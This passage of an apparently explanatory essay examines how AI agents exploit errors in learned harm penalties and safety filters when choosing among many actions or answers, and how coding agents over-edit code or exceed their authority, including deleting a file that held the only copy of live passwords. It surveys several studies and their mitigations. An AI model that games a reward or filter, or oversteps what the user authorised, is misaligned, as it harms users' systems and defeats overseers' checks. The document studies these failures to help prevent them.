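Even with a correct zero point, a learned score contains errors, and an agent that compares many actions can exploit them. Suppose ten actions each do a true harm of 1, and the learned estimate of d for each is 1 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each action has a 0.16 probability of scoring zero or below, and so looking harmless or better. The probability that at least one of the ten does is 0.82. If all ten earn slightly more task reward than a harmless alternative, an agent with a one-sided penalty will usually find a harmful action it can take without being penalized.

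| Error the agent can exploit | One action | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided: score of zero or below | 0.16 | 0.82 | nearly 1 |
| Two-sided: score within 0.1 of zero | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

A two-sided penalty still applies when a harmful action looks like a large improvement, but it misses harmful actions that score near zero. With enough actions to choose from, the agent will find one of those too.

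Checking randomly chosen actions would not reveal the problem. The average one-sided penalty for these actions is 1.08, slightly more than the true harm, because the formula replaces negative scores with zero. The penalty fails only when the agent selects the actions whose harm is most underestimated.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied this kind of selection in language models in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. A model writes N answers, a learned filter removes those it scores as unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. The filter resembles a one-sided penalty with a very large weight, because it excludes answers below a safety threshold but gives no credit for extra safety above it.

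In a toy version, 39 per cent of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1 per cent were unsafe and passed by mistake, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe answers that passed as for the safe ones. With one answer, the procedure returned an unsafe answer in 2.3 per cent of the cases in which it returned anything. With 8,192 answers, it did so in 99.96 per cent, and the true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random among the answers that passed didn't increase the risk. Wachi and colleagues proved that returning an unsafe answer can become almost certain even when the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small.

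Results with real models were milder. The researchers drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from a seven-billion-parameter model and used a separate classifier to judge safety. As the number of answers considered for each prompt rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1 to 13.4 per cent. When only the reward model was changed, the share fell to 6.8 per cent. Considering more answers is therefore dangerous when the score used to make the final choice tends to favour harms that the safety measure has missed, but it can help when that score favours safe answers.

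*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related winner's curse, in which the option that scores best tends to have a score that is too high. True reward may rise and then fall as selection becomes stronger, so a designer can look for the peak and stop there. Finding the peak requires some measure of true reward, which the learned score was meant to replace.

### Improvements nobody asked for

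Sometimes a change is correctly scored as an improvement on some measure, but nobody asked for it. Coding agents provide the best recent evidence. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs by five leading models that passed their tests but changed far more code than necessary. Of these, 64 per cent added broad checks or fallbacks, 35 per cent altered the code's outputs or other effects, and 24 per cent added features such as plots or more polished reports. If a designer scored programs by their features and protective checks, a one-sided penalty would not penalise many of these additions.

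Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, directly measured whether changes to code were necessary. They took 7,660 successful sets of changes by 18 models, undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests. If the program still passed without a block, they counted that block as unneeded. This test comes close to Krakovna's definition of a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the task, and it doesn't require ranking programs.

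On a standard set of Python tasks, 11 per cent of an agent's blocks of code were unneeded on average. Goel and colleagues probed such blocks and found that 89 per cent changed how the program behaved. Human developers had slightly more unneeded code by the same measure, about 14 per cent. Agents had more under a stricter check that also looked at behaviour, though that check used the developers' own solutions as its standard. Some of the agents' additions were useful, as they often added or strengthened tests. In an experiment with artificial bugs, these tests caught 23 per cent of the bugs that the official tests missed. A penalty on every unrequested change would discourage such tests as well as the unneeded code.

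Other changes go beyond what the user has authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, but one that looked like an old backup held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of four agent products deleted it. On a measure of tidiness, this is an improvement. The deletion would also have been acceptable if the user had asked for it, so a ranking of folders can't determine whether it was acceptable without taking into account what the user had authorised.

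Across 500 harmless requests and about 7,500 runs, three products exceeded their authority in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. *SNARE* (2026) found such behaviour in 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs, but its tests deliberately concentrated on the situations most likely to provoke it, so this figure does not estimate how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use.

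### Charging for doubt, and asking first

Designers can make a one-sided penalty more cautious by adding a safety margin to the estimated loss before discarding gains. With the ten harmful actions from before, and a harmless action whose score has the same kind of error, the results are:

| Margin | Chance that at least one of ten harmful actions is free | Average charge for a harmless action |
|---|---|---|
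| 0 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.01 |

This protection also discourages harmless actions, since a margin of 2 deters them almost as much as a true harm of 2 would. Margins work better if they depend on how uncertain each score is, so that familiar actions get only small penalties. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this kind of pessimism when choosing among a language model's answers, without retraining the reward model. It also cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it. In the example, averaging four independent scores would lower the risk from 0.82 to 0.21 without any margin, but mistakes that all four share would remain.

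Wachi and colleagues tried limiting how strongly the procedure favours high-scoring answers. The limit kept the risk from growing without bound as N increased, but it couldn't remove unsafe answers that had already passed the filter. With the second reward model, the limited procedure returned unsafe answers in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.8 per cent for ordinary selection.

The agent can also ask before it acts. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, the product that asks before continuing exceeded its authority in only 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs. With one model, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent across products, so much of the difference came from the software around the model, although the products differ in more than whether they ask. Stating the limits in the request also helped, but this works only for limits the user thinks to mention. One product never exceeded the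 limits when the request stated them, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs when the researchers removed that statement.

Asking the agent to review its own work is less reliable. Goel and colleagues had models justify each change and withdraw any they couldn't justify. About two thirds of the withdrawn code was unneeded, but the models withdrew only 36 per cent of all the unneeded code. Automatically removing whatever the available tests didn't require eliminated 67 per cent of the unneeded code, but more than half of the code removed was needed, and about one program in nine stopped passing the official tests.

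Telling an agent about consequences may help where a penalty makes it too cautious. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. Penalizing harmful favours made the agents safer, partly because they cooperated less. When an automatic check instead showed the agents which code had broken something for others, harmful favours fell from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent, while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5 to 87 per cent.
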